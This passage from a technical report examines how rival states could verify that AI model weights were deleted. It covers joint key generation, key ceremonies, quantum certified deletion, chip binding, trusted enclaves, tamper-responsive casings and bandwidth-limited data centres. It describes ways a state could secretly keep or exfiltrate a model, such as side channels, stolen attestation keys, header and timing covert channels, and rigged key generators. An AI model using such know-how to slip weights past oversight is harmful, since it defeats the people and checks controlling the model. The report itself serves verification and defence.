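Within those machines, the weights must be unencrypted because the chips do arithmetic on them. The second requirement is that unencrypted weights never leave protected memory, whether to storage or over the network between chips. This is difficult to guarantee against the machines' owner. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that an attacker might extract weights from the chips through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as power use. This would be much easier for a developer attacking its own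 secure hardware than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

The third requirement is that no key leaks. This includes both the master key and the data key, which servers must hold while they decrypt the weights. Scher and Thiergart describe encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, but they think a physical attack could extract a chip's private key unless the chip's makers harden it substantially.

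Inspectors also have to confirm that they are destroying the right key. Encrypted data looks like random noise, so a state could encrypt a terabyte of junk, destroy its key in front of inspectors and keep the real model elsewhere. To catch this, the parties could decrypt the files one last time inside a sealed machine, run the model and compare its answers with those of the model the state had been using. This would expose a decoy, but not a second copy of the real model encrypted under another key.

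### From a terabyte to 32 bytes

A terabyte of weights is about 31 billion times larger than a 256-bit key, which takes up 32 bytes, so the key is far easier to guard. The parties can keep it in one module in one safe, with cameras on the door and a short list of people who may enter, while the encrypted weights sit on thousands of drives that need less protection.

The key is also far easier to steal than the weights. Written in hexadecimal, it is 64 characters long, which fits on a slip of paper and which a determined person could memorise. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes less than 3 nanoseconds. Equipment that monitors for large transfers might detect a terabyte of weights, but it would almost certainly miss a 32-byte key in a data centre's normal traffic. As with the weights, copying the key leaves the original unchanged, so an inspection of the module would not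 reveal that a copy had been made.

Encryption can even increase the risk if it makes inspectors less careful. A state might openly send encrypted backups to a dozen sites, arguing that they are useless without the key. If someone has kept the key, each backup is a complete copy of the model. Verifiers therefore have reason to limit where the encrypted files go and to wipe or destroy them after the key is gone. Wiping them also guards against later code-breaking. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion*, note that future advances in cryptanalysis might expose data that is safe today.

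Because storage is becoming denser, Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft recommends against shredding or pulverising drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data. Inspectors who choose physical destruction could instead use the stronger methods it lists, such as melting or incineration.

### A master key that no state ever holds

A state that supplied the random number generator could rig it to produce keys that look random but that the state can calculate again later. It could then recover the key without stealing it or getting anything out of the building.

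The remedy is for rival parties to generate the key together. In the simplest method, each of three parties produces 32 random bytes on its own equipment, and a device combines them bit by bit:

*K* = *r*₁ ⊕ *r*₂ ⊕ *r*₃,

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. If even one party's bytes are random and secret, *K* is completely unpredictable to the others. But the device that does the combining holds the whole key for a moment, and it could save a copy.

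Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. It uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a fixed number *g* to a power is easy, but finding that power from the result is infeasible for ordinary computers. The parties proceed as follows.

1. Each party picks a secret number *xᵢ* inside its own security module and publishes *Yᵢ* = *g*^*xᵢ*.
2. Anyone can multiply the published values to get the joint public key, *Y* = *Y*₁*Y*₂*Y*₃ = *g*^(*x*₁+*x*₂+*x*₃). The matching master key is the sum of the three secrets, which nobody ever calculates.
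3. To wrap a data key, the training hardware picks a random number *k* in protected memory, stores *g*^*k*, and encrypts the data key with a key derived from *Y*^*k*. It then forgets *k*.
4. To unwrap the data key, each party's module raises *g*^*k* to its own secret power. The product of the three results is *Y*^*k*.

Each module needs to encrypt the result it sends to the training hardware, or an eavesdropper could unwrap the data key too. If one party sees the other two's values, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, before publishing its own, it can pick a number *z* and publish *g*^*z*/(*Y*₁*Y*₂). The joint key is then *g*^*z*, and that party alone knows the master key. To prevent this, all three parties first publish a digital fingerprint of their values, reveal the values only after every fingerprint is published, and prove that they know the secrets behind them.

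For deletion, the parties meet and destroy their modules in front of one another. Because the method needs all three secrets, destroying any one is enough. A rival government that has crushed its own module therefore knows that the master key is gone, whatever the prover has kept. A country that holds no share only has to trust that at least one of the three parties destroyed its secret.

In return, the prover gives up a good deal of control. Any of the parties could destroy the master key during a permitted run, or stop the run from restarting after a hardware failure by refusing to unwrap a data key. Threshold secret sharing would let, say, any three of five parties unwrap keys, but at least three would have to destroy their shares to destroy the master key.

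A large enough quantum computer could also recover the master key from the joint public key *Y*, which mathematically determines it, even years after the parties crushed their modules. An agreement meant to last would need a version of the arrangement built on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve.

The table assumes that unwrapping takes every party's share and that at least one party other than the prover is honest.

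| What the prover might try | Does joint control of the master key stop it? |
|---|---|
| Back up the master key | Yes |
| Rig its own random number generator | Yes, for the master key |
| Hide encrypted weights on an undeclared drive | Yes, once an honest party destroys its share |
| Record a data key while servers are using it | No |
| Copy plain weights out of a chip's memory | No |
| Save a checkpoint without encrypting it | No |
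| Train a second model at a secret site | No |

Joint control is therefore most useful for a monitored run whose hardware the verifier already partly trusts. A state planning a secret run would have no reason to let its rivals hold the key.

### How the internet's root key ceremonies work

Witnessed key ceremonies are already routine. The best known protect the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. The system's top-level signing key, called the root key, lets computers check that the answers they receive are genuine. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages this key and holds the ceremonies in front of outside participants called trusted community representatives.

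The signing follows a fixed schedule. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how, a month or two in advance, Verisign prepares a file listing the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter. IANA stores the file securely until the ceremony. Some ceremonies also include generating new keys, retiring equipment or replacing representatives.

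IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists two hardware security modules for destruction on 30 April 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists two more for destruction on 12 August in El Segundo, California. IANA broadcast both ceremonies live and provides formal audit footage separately. Parties to an AI agreement could adopt much of this procedure, especially the published agenda and the recordings that anyone can examine afterwards.

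But a key can survive the destruction of a module that holds it. The April ceremony included destroying modules in Virginia, yet the August ceremony in California still signed keys for the next quarter. IANA wants the root key to survive the loss of any single device, while the parties to a deletion want the key to be destroyed with the device. The people at a root ceremony also share an interest in keeping the key safe and use equipment that IANA provides, but rival states would each have to bring their own module. Video of a machine crushing a module cannot show whether someone copied the key a year earlier, so generating the key jointly matters more than filming the module's destruction.

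### Quantum proof that data was given up unread

With ordinary data, a recipient can always keep a copy of an encrypted file and wait for the key to leak. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) contrasts this with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly lost access to its contents. The paper presents an encryption scheme that gives a similar assurance for data, relying on the fact that nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state.

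The sender generates random bits and encodes each one in a single particle, such as a photon, using one of two settings called bases. Measuring the particle in the same basis returns the bit, while using the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender keeps the choice of bases secret, uses the bits in one basis to mask the message, and reserves the bits in the other for checking.

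To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the checking basis and sends back the results as ordinary bits. The sender compares these results with the check bits. If they match, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the bits that masked the message, so learning the key later will not help recover it.

Suppose a recipient cheats by measuring every particle in the message basis, hoping to unmask the message once the key leaks. Each answer for a check bit is then a coin toss, so with 100 check bits the recipient has almost no chance of getting them all right. Subtler attacks measure some particles one way and some the other, or store them for later. To cover those, Broadbent and Islam use an uncertainty relation, which for *n* particles has the form

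H_min(*X* | *E*) + H_max(*Z* | *Z*′) ≥ *n*.

The first term measures how hard it is for a cheating recipient to guess the message-basis results *X* from what they kept, *E*. The second measures how much uncertainty remains about the correct deletion answers *Z* given the recipient's answers *Z*′. Good deletion answers make the second term small, so the first has to be large. The scheme also hashes the masking bits, so any few that the recipient managed to keep are useless.

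*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first experimental demonstration of quantum certified deletion. The team sent single photons to a receiver that could measure them in either basis. With two possible states per photon, 0.96 per cent of results were wrong, well below the 11 per cent at which the method stops working, and each message photon carried 0.84 bits. With four and eight states, each message photon carried 1.60 and 1.85 bits respectively, but error rates were higher.

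About 1,000 photons a second passed through the apparatus. At 0.84 bits per photon, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 300 years, not counting the photons used for checking. A 256-bit key would need only about 305 message photons, or a third of a second. But the receiver measured the photons as they arrived, because storing them would have required a quantum memory, which the researchers described as not yet fully realised. They suggested a use that avoids storage, in which a sender keeps transmitting keys or software licences and the recipient keeps proving that it has deleted each one, until it needs to use one.

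Theorists have since reduced the number of quantum bits this approach needs. Earlier schemes that met the standard definition of security without assuming idealised hash functions needed a number of quantum bits for each bit of data that grew with the desired level of security. At 128 quantum bits per bit, a terabyte needs about 10¹⁵. Chung and colleagues reduced the requirement to little more than one per bit for long messages, or roughly 8 × 10¹² for a terabyte. A developer could also protect only the 32-byte key this way and store the weights as an ordinary encrypted file, but the weights would then be only as safe as the ordinary encryption.

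*Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) describes a scheme in which the data's owner needs only a normal computer, although the server storing the data must be a quantum one. Anyone can check the deletion certificate, which would suit an agreement with many members. The owner can also retrieve the data and delete it from the server in one step. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) had already shown how an owner could test, without destroying the data, whether someone had stolen it from a quantum server. If the hardware existed, a custodian could use such methods to show that it had never leaked a sealed copy of a model.

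Quantum certificates of deletion would not help with a model that a state has already trained or run. Broadbent and Islam's guarantee holds only if the recipient does not see the key until after the deletion. They point out that someone with both the key and the encrypted message could read the message without disturbing the quantum state, then produce a valid certificate. A developer is in an even stronger position, because its chips held the weights as ordinary numbers throughout training. It could encode the weights in photons afterwards and delete the photons, but that would prove only that the photons no longer carried the model. The same applies to a data key that a server has already used.

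Some researchers are looking for ways to let people use a model without receiving it as ordinary data. *Obfuscation and outsourced computation with certified deletion* (2023) gives a theoretical method for encoding a program so that someone can run it and later prove that they deleted it. In *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (2024), Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues propose sending weights to a user as very weak pulses of light. The user combines the pulses with their own data and returns the remaining light, and the sender uses the added noise to estimate how much the user could have learned about the weights. In simulations of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, accuracy exceeded 96 per cent with a leak of less than 0.1 bits per weight. Losses in a local or city-wide fibre network could raise the leak to as much as 4 bits per weight, which is the number of bits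 Kimi K3 uses to store each parameter. The researchers expect larger networks to leak less. The sender still has the full weights in an ordinary file that it can copy.

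## Can weights be tied to particular chips?

A developer can tie weights to particular chips by encrypting them with a key that never leaves those chips. This technique, called device binding, is meant to fix a weakness of cryptographic erasure, which fails if somebody has copied the key. A state that wanted to keep a bound model would have to keep one of the right chips or break into one. Whether that reassures a rival depends on how well the chips resist tampering by their owner and on whether the weights ever existed outside the chips.

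### How the binding works

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) sets out a complete design for use in phones, vehicles and other devices outside data centres. Weights are easy to steal from these devices because the main processor and the AI accelerator often share memory. On one small Nvidia computer of this kind, Naskar recovered every byte of three small models using only ordinary administrator rights.

Tessera uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Tessera has three layers of keys.

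1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own key pair. It burns the private key into microscopic fuses on the chip, where only a small security processor can read it, and puts the public key in a certificate.
2. For each model, the developer picks a random 256-bit key, *k*, and encrypts the weights with it. The developer then encrypts *k* with the chip's public key, together with a fingerprint, *H*, that identifies the application allowed to use the model. The result is a short file, *B* = Enc(public key, *k* ‖ *H*), where ‖ means that one string follows the other.
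3. When the application starts, the security processor decrypts *B* and compares *H* with the application's signature. If they match, it loads *k* into a decryption circuit beside the accelerator, in registers that no software can read.

The weights stay encrypted in the device's main memory. As the accelerator needs them, the circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time into a small memory inside the chip. If another program interrupts, the hardware wipes that memory and the key before that program can run. A thief who copied everything stored on the device would have the encrypted weights and *B*, which are useless without the private key.

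Nobody has yet manufactured the chip. Naskar measured encryption and memory speeds on existing machines, and calculated from them that Tessera would reduce memory bandwidth by only 1.6 per cent.

Tying weights to chips is attractive for deletion because inspectors can count and crush chips. A developer that bound a model to 1,000 chips would make 1,000 versions of *B*, and destroying all 1,000 private keys would make every encrypted copy of the model unreadable. Because the keys are in permanent fuses, destroying them might mean destroying the chips, which a state would give up less readily than its disk drives.

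But Tessera protects a developer's product from its customers. The developer chooses *k* and starts with the unencrypted weights, and it could keep both. In a deletion, the developer is the party that other states distrust, so the hardware would have to generate *k* and encrypt the weights before anyone could read them. The manufacturer could also cheat, because Naskar's design allows it to generate the private keys and inject them into the chips. A state that controlled the factory could therefore keep a list of the keys.

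Naskar also assumes that nobody opens the chip, disturbs it to cause errors, measures its power use or tampers with it before delivery. A state trying to save a valuable model might attempt all four.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Many data-centre processors already isolate code and data from the machine's owner in a trusted execution environment. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of these environments: the hardware prevents even the operating system from reading the protected memory, turns off debugging tools, and can produce a signed statement of which code it is running.

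Producing and checking this statement is called attestation. As the machine starts up, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and stores the fingerprints in a protected record. The hardware signs the record with a key that traces back to one built into it. A remote key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If both checks pass, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, itself encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it.

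Attestation could show inspectors what the machines were doing during training, which binding alone cannot. A prover could show that its machines had run an approved training program from the first step, and that this program generated its own key and saved checkpoints only in encrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a similar suggestion, that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of training so that even its own staff cannot read them directly. Their paper covers only running finished models, though, and they warn that insecure backups can undo the protection.

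The technology is more mature for running models than for training them, though a deletion agreement would need protection most during training. Nvidia brought it to accelerators with its Hopper generation of chips, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, April 2025) described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked only within a single server, whereas training a large model takes many servers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also lists AMD and Amazon hardware, but reports that most current work still concerns running models and that the industry has no common format for attestation.

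### What happens when the owner attacks the machine

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks that defeated these protections on current processors. The best known is TEE.fail, by a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. It requires physical access to the machine. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called it cheap, simple and effective against the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to undermine the protection on Nvidia's accelerators too.

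The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the research extends to the company's recent server processors, including the Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD had responded the same way a month earlier to a different team's attack, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025). According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that its protection could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

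Chipmakers sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access. But updates address only reported attacks, and a state that had found its own attack would not report it.

The chipmakers' position makes some sense for cloud computing. A customer who rents a server mainly worries about hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company has guards, locks and a reputation to keep. Schneier objects that physical access is what these environments are supposed to protect against. His objection is decisive when a state has to prove that it deleted a model, because the state owns the building, employs the guards and decides who opens a server. It can also buy identical chips and practise on them for months in a government laboratory before touching one that holds the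 model.

A prover with a stolen signing key could make an ordinary, unprotected computer produce a valid attestation. The key server would then release the decryption key for the weights, and the prover could save an unencrypted copy of the model. Inspectors checking the attestation from abroad would find the correct signature and fingerprints.

The prover also doesn't have to succeed before the deletion. It could copy the encrypted weights, keep one of the chips that can decrypt them, and work on that chip for years. The verifier therefore has to make sure that every such chip is destroyed or removed from the prover's control, because wiping the keys through software alone isn't enough.

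### Casings that respond to intrusion

A stronger approach puts the accelerator inside a casing that detects attempts to open it. The report series *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes such a system, called flexHEG. Each sealed casing would contain one or more AI chips, their memory and a guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the chips and the outside world. The guarantee processor could require weights to be encrypted before they leave the casing, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. If somebody breached the casing, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chips.

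Devices that train a model together must constantly exchange data. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne describe, the operator first declares which devices may communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its permitted partners, generates a temporary key, and sends each partner a copy that only that partner can decrypt. From then on, anyone tapping the cables sees only encrypted data. Encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take the equivalent of roughly 3 per cent of an Nvidia H100's computing power, and encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its main memory would take about 11 per cent. Specialised circuits could do the encryption instead.

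The casing is a harder engineering problem than the encryption. One method embeds a fine conducting mesh in the walls and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. When a sensor detects an intrusion, the device could destroy the AI chip with a surge of voltage, permanently alter thousands of microscopic switches in its circuits, or ignite a reactive material on its surface. A battery has to keep the sensors working when the power is off. The casing also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a gap that an attacker could put tools through.

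A physically unclonable function could do part of this without a battery. It derives a key from tiny, random differences between manufactured objects, so the device does not have to store the key. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the casing as the object. The device would measure the mesh in the casing's walls and calculate its key from the result, so damaging the mesh would destroy the key. But the calculation can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there.

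For some agreements, such as a limit on computing power, a casing that only shows signs of tampering would be enough. A state that wants to exceed the limit has to tamper with many chips, and inspectors will probably notice some of them. A casing that protects weights has to wipe its keys before an intruder reaches them, because a broken seal found a month later would prove that the state cheated but would not undo the copying.

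In April 2025, four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the main US standard for such hardware. They protect cryptographic processors, which are much simpler than AI accelerators. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best casings available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

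So far, FlexHEG is a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use. Petrie and Aarne wanted the full system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that if a manufacturer built it into its chips, unprotected chips would drop out of frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Adding it to existing machines, for example by replacing their network cards, would be quicker but would give an attacker more opportunities to disconnect it.

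### Hardware that can only run a model

An ordinary accelerator will run any program, including one that copies the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe a more restrictive device, the secure weight module. It would hold the weights in memory that can be written only once, and its fixed circuits could do nothing except run the model. It would have no operating system, and users could only send it inputs and receive outputs. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device cannot release its weights. Such a proof is impractical for a general-purpose chip with billions of transistors.

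The secure weight module is only a proposal, and Gekker and colleagues expect a complete version to be several years from production. Leading firms estimate that making hardware resist tampering by states will take 18 months to four years. The module would also not prevent distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers.

Inspectors could delete a model by crushing the modules that contain it, if it had never been stored anywhere else. But the modules cannot train a model, so it has to come from other machines, whose operators could keep a copy.

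*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026 by the US research institute RAND, applies similar thinking to a whole building. It proposes data centres that run trained models in strictly separated compartments, connected in places by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. The buildings would meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

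RAND considers the technology proven enough to build these centres now, but advises starting with detailed design and prototypes. The centres would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They are designed to keep foreign states out. A suspect state that owned the building could bypass the diodes or let its own technicians into the sealed areas, so the design would be useful for verifying deletion only if somebody else controlled the building.

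The start-up Taalas uses the most complete form of binding, building a model's weights into the chip's circuitry. Each chip can only ever run that one model. Inspectors who knew how many chips the factory had made could count them and check that every one was destroyed, which is impossible with files. But the engineers who lay out the circuits need the unencrypted weights. The design files and the masks (the patterns the factory uses to print the chips) also contain the whole model. A well-equipped laboratory might also be able to take a chip apart and read the weights from its wiring.

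| Approach | What exists | What is still only a design |
|---|---|---|
| Device-bound encryption (Tessera) | Speed measurements on existing devices | The chip |
| Trusted execution environments | Processors and accelerators on sale | Protection against the machine's owner |
| FlexHEG | A power-measuring prototype, and certified casings for simpler processors | Tamper-responsive casings for AI accelerators |
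| Secure weight module | Related cryptographic hardware | The module |
| RAND's secure data centre | The component technologies | The building |
| Weights in silicon | Chips for single models | A way to account for design files and masks |

### Whose hardware would rivals trust?

However good the casing, a verifier would worry that a prover who made it had built in a secret way to open it, while the prover would worry that a rival's hardware could spy on its work or shut down its chips. Similar suspicions have arisen before. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

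They think rivals might design the hardware together from scratch, with each side having to justify every choice. This would make it harder to slip in a weakness, because a feature that served no stated purpose would attract attention. Joint design matters most for the casing, because engineers can check processor logic or software that somebody else has written but have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier works.

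If the rivals cannot work together that closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to a shared specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs needs protection too, so Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's casing inside the other's. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the devices if they believed the blocs would not collude.

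Duplicate processors would stop a prover from programming its own processor to send out the weights, because the rival's processor would not produce the same output. They would not protect a secret that both processors hold, since either could leak it through a hidden channel. The blocs would therefore have to split the decryption key between them. With nested casings, the verifier should assume that the prover can open the casing it made, and should rely only on the other.

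Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the casings for the other's chips. This would suit weights well, because the bloc that wants the weights to stay inside would build the casing. It would suit the prover less, unless the prover could be sure that the casing contained no transmitter or remote off switch.

The parties would also have to check that factories followed the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and inspectors from each bloc in the factories, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and much more thorough tests on about 1 in 1,000 finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, this sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for spot checks of memory. The factory would then distribute devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not arrange to receive the ones it had altered.

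These odds are useful against a state that needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a finished model "may only require compromising one device", and the sampling has only a one in a thousand chance of selecting a single altered device for thorough testing. Distributing devices at random helps, unless the state is a large customer. Suppose it has altered 30 devices and buys a tenth of the total supply. It has a 96 per cent chance of receiving at least one of the 30, while the chance that any of them is selected for testing is 3 per cent.

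| Altered devices | Chance that sampling picks at least one | Chance that a buyer of one tenth receives at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 96% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | virtually certain |

With so many inspectors in the factory, altering even 30 devices would be difficult, so Aarne and Petrie expect that cheats would look for an easier route, most obviously attacking devices after delivery. To guard against this, they propose random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras, and logs that record and explain every period when a device was switched off. They would also send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, because the prover could otherwise take them to a laboratory. If 1 in 1,000 devices failed each month in a data centre with 100,000, the prover would have a legitimate reason to remove 100 every month.

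A large model is split into shards across many accelerators, so the parties could also make a single breach less valuable by giving each device only the key to its own shard. A prover whose model was divided among 64 devices would then need to break into at least 64, risking a tamper response each time. The system would have to record permanently which shard each device may receive. Otherwise the prover could steal one device's identity and use it to request all the shards in turn.

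### Copies made before the weights were bound

Like cryptographic erasure, binding protects only weights that have been inside the protected hardware since training began. For a monitored run, the devices would generate the random starting weights themselves, and would have to encrypt the traffic between them as carefully as the checkpoints. Each step of training makes a small change to the weights, so the weights after *T* steps are

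*W*(*T*) = *W*(0) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ(*T*).

A prover that knew the starting weights and could read every change sent over the network could add the changes to those weights and get the finished model without opening any device.

Binding weights to chips comes too late if inspectors discover a training run only after it has finished. A state could move the finished model into jointly designed devices with perfect casings and later destroy every device, but any copy made before the move would remain.

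A state could also avoid protected hardware. Even if every new AI chip came in a flexHEG casing, large numbers of older, unprotected chips would remain in use for years. Aarne and Petrie propose an international census of these chips, based on manufacturers' sales records and government registers, and hope to recall some of them to add the protection. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because a fairly small number of companies own them. But they acknowledge that it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre, since a government may be able to make companies falsify their records.

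## Can inspectors show that no copy left the data centre?

Wiping servers, destroying keys and crushing chips cannot rule out that someone copied the weights beforehand. To rule out an earlier copy, inspectors need a record of where the weights have been since training began, made by equipment that the prover does not control. If the record shows that less data left the building than the model contains, no complete copy left by the routes that the equipment monitored.

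### Confining the weights to a few sites

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model in the data centre that trained it, or in a few monitored sites, so that the verifier knows everywhere it runs. This would also help with deletion, because inspectors would have a short list of places to wipe. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years. The protection has to hold against the state that operates the site, so they suggest that countries work on it together. They warn that security against the most capable states could take many years, and want work to begin early.

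Some developers already limit outgoing data to protect their own models. Anthropic does so, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. In the security standard by Thiergart and colleagues, hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even when nobody notices the theft. The standard assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), such limits work only if they cover every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights.

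### How long a leak would take

The time needed to leak a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can get out. The table applies this to a 1 TB model and shows how much data could leave during a 90-day training run.

| Outgoing rate | Time to leak 1 TB | Total over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 GB/s (an ordinary 100 Gbit/s link) | 80 seconds | 97,000 TB |
| 5 MB/s | 2.3 days | 39 TB |
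| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 7.8 TB |
| 125 kB/s | 93 days | 0.97 TB |
| 1 kB/s | 32 years | 0.0078 TB (7.8 GB) |

If outgoing traffic were limited to 1 MB/s, seven complete copies of the model could leave before training ended. At 1 kB/s, less than 1 per cent of it could leave, and inspectors could be sure of that without reading or understanding the traffic. The limit has to stay in place until the weights are gone, because even a slow leak could eventually add up to a complete copy.

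Even at the lowest rate in the table, something valuable could get out. A smaller model trained to imitate the large one could fit into 7.8 GB, which holds about 15 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A 32-byte encryption key could be sent out in about a thirtieth of a second, so encrypted weights have to stay inside the building too.

A site that only trains models could probably manage with an outbound limit of 1 kB/s, which still lets engineers send out 86 MB of progress reports a day, but that limit would be too low for a site that serves customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model that is not subject to the limit, and the weaker model writes the full reply.

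Weights are harder to confine when training runs across several sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate very roughly that, with methods that reduce communication, each group of machines training a 405-billion-parameter model would need to send about 13 MB/s. That is enough to move 1 TB in 21 hours. Inspectors would have to treat all the sites and the links between them as one enclosed area.

Scher and Thiergart propose the 125 kB/s limit in the table for a different purpose, to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together. Loading an 812 GB model at that rate would take about 75 days, so they would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. To keep weights inside, the fast connection would have to carry data inward only.

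### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

When a data centre has to send out a lot of data, inspectors need a way to check what the data is without reading a rival's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure gateway device for this. The device is designed to stop a prover from sending the results of undeclared work out of a data centre, and stolen weights would have to pass through it too.

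1. Inspectors make sure that every link between the AI machines and the outside world passes through a gateway. The best position is just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. If traffic inside the building is encrypted as well, the prover stores the keys so that a later check can decrypt it.
2. The prover and the verifier each supply random numbers from their own equipment. As when rivals generate a key together, both commit to their numbers before revealing them, so neither side can choose the combined result.
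3. The gateway rewrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender can fill in freely. Otherwise the prover could use them as a code. For example, a machine opening a connection can pick from about 28,000 port numbers, and each choice can convey nearly 15 bits. The gateway replaces such values with the agreed random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right machine. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.
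4. A processor supplied by the verifier computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
5. An optical splitter on that fibre sends a copy of the light to the prover. The splitter has no electronics and cannot alter the signal. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else, while other splitters let the verifier check the equipment that the prover controls.
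6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. For each one, the prover has to supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks that it produces the same hash and reruns the work that supposedly generated it. The verifier learns the result but does not see the data.

Splitters are central to the design because they remove the need for both sides to trust the same processor. According to Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed.

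The prover might still worry that the verifier could work out customers' messages from the hashes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable packet, the verifier could compute every possible hash in advance and look up which token matched. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this, because there are far too many combinations to try.

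Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of traffic for each year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need another 200 petabytes for the hashes. Both storage figures are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that every token travels in its own packet, with about 200 bytes of packaging.

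Nobody has built the device yet, though its main components are already in use elsewhere. The German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable devices to record trading. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They put the materials for a data centre with 200,000 accelerators at under $1 million, or about 0.01 per cent of the cost of the facility, even with 100 times the expected traffic.

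### Would random challenges catch one copy?

The formula for spot checks of memory also applies to random challenges. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent probability, however much traffic there is.

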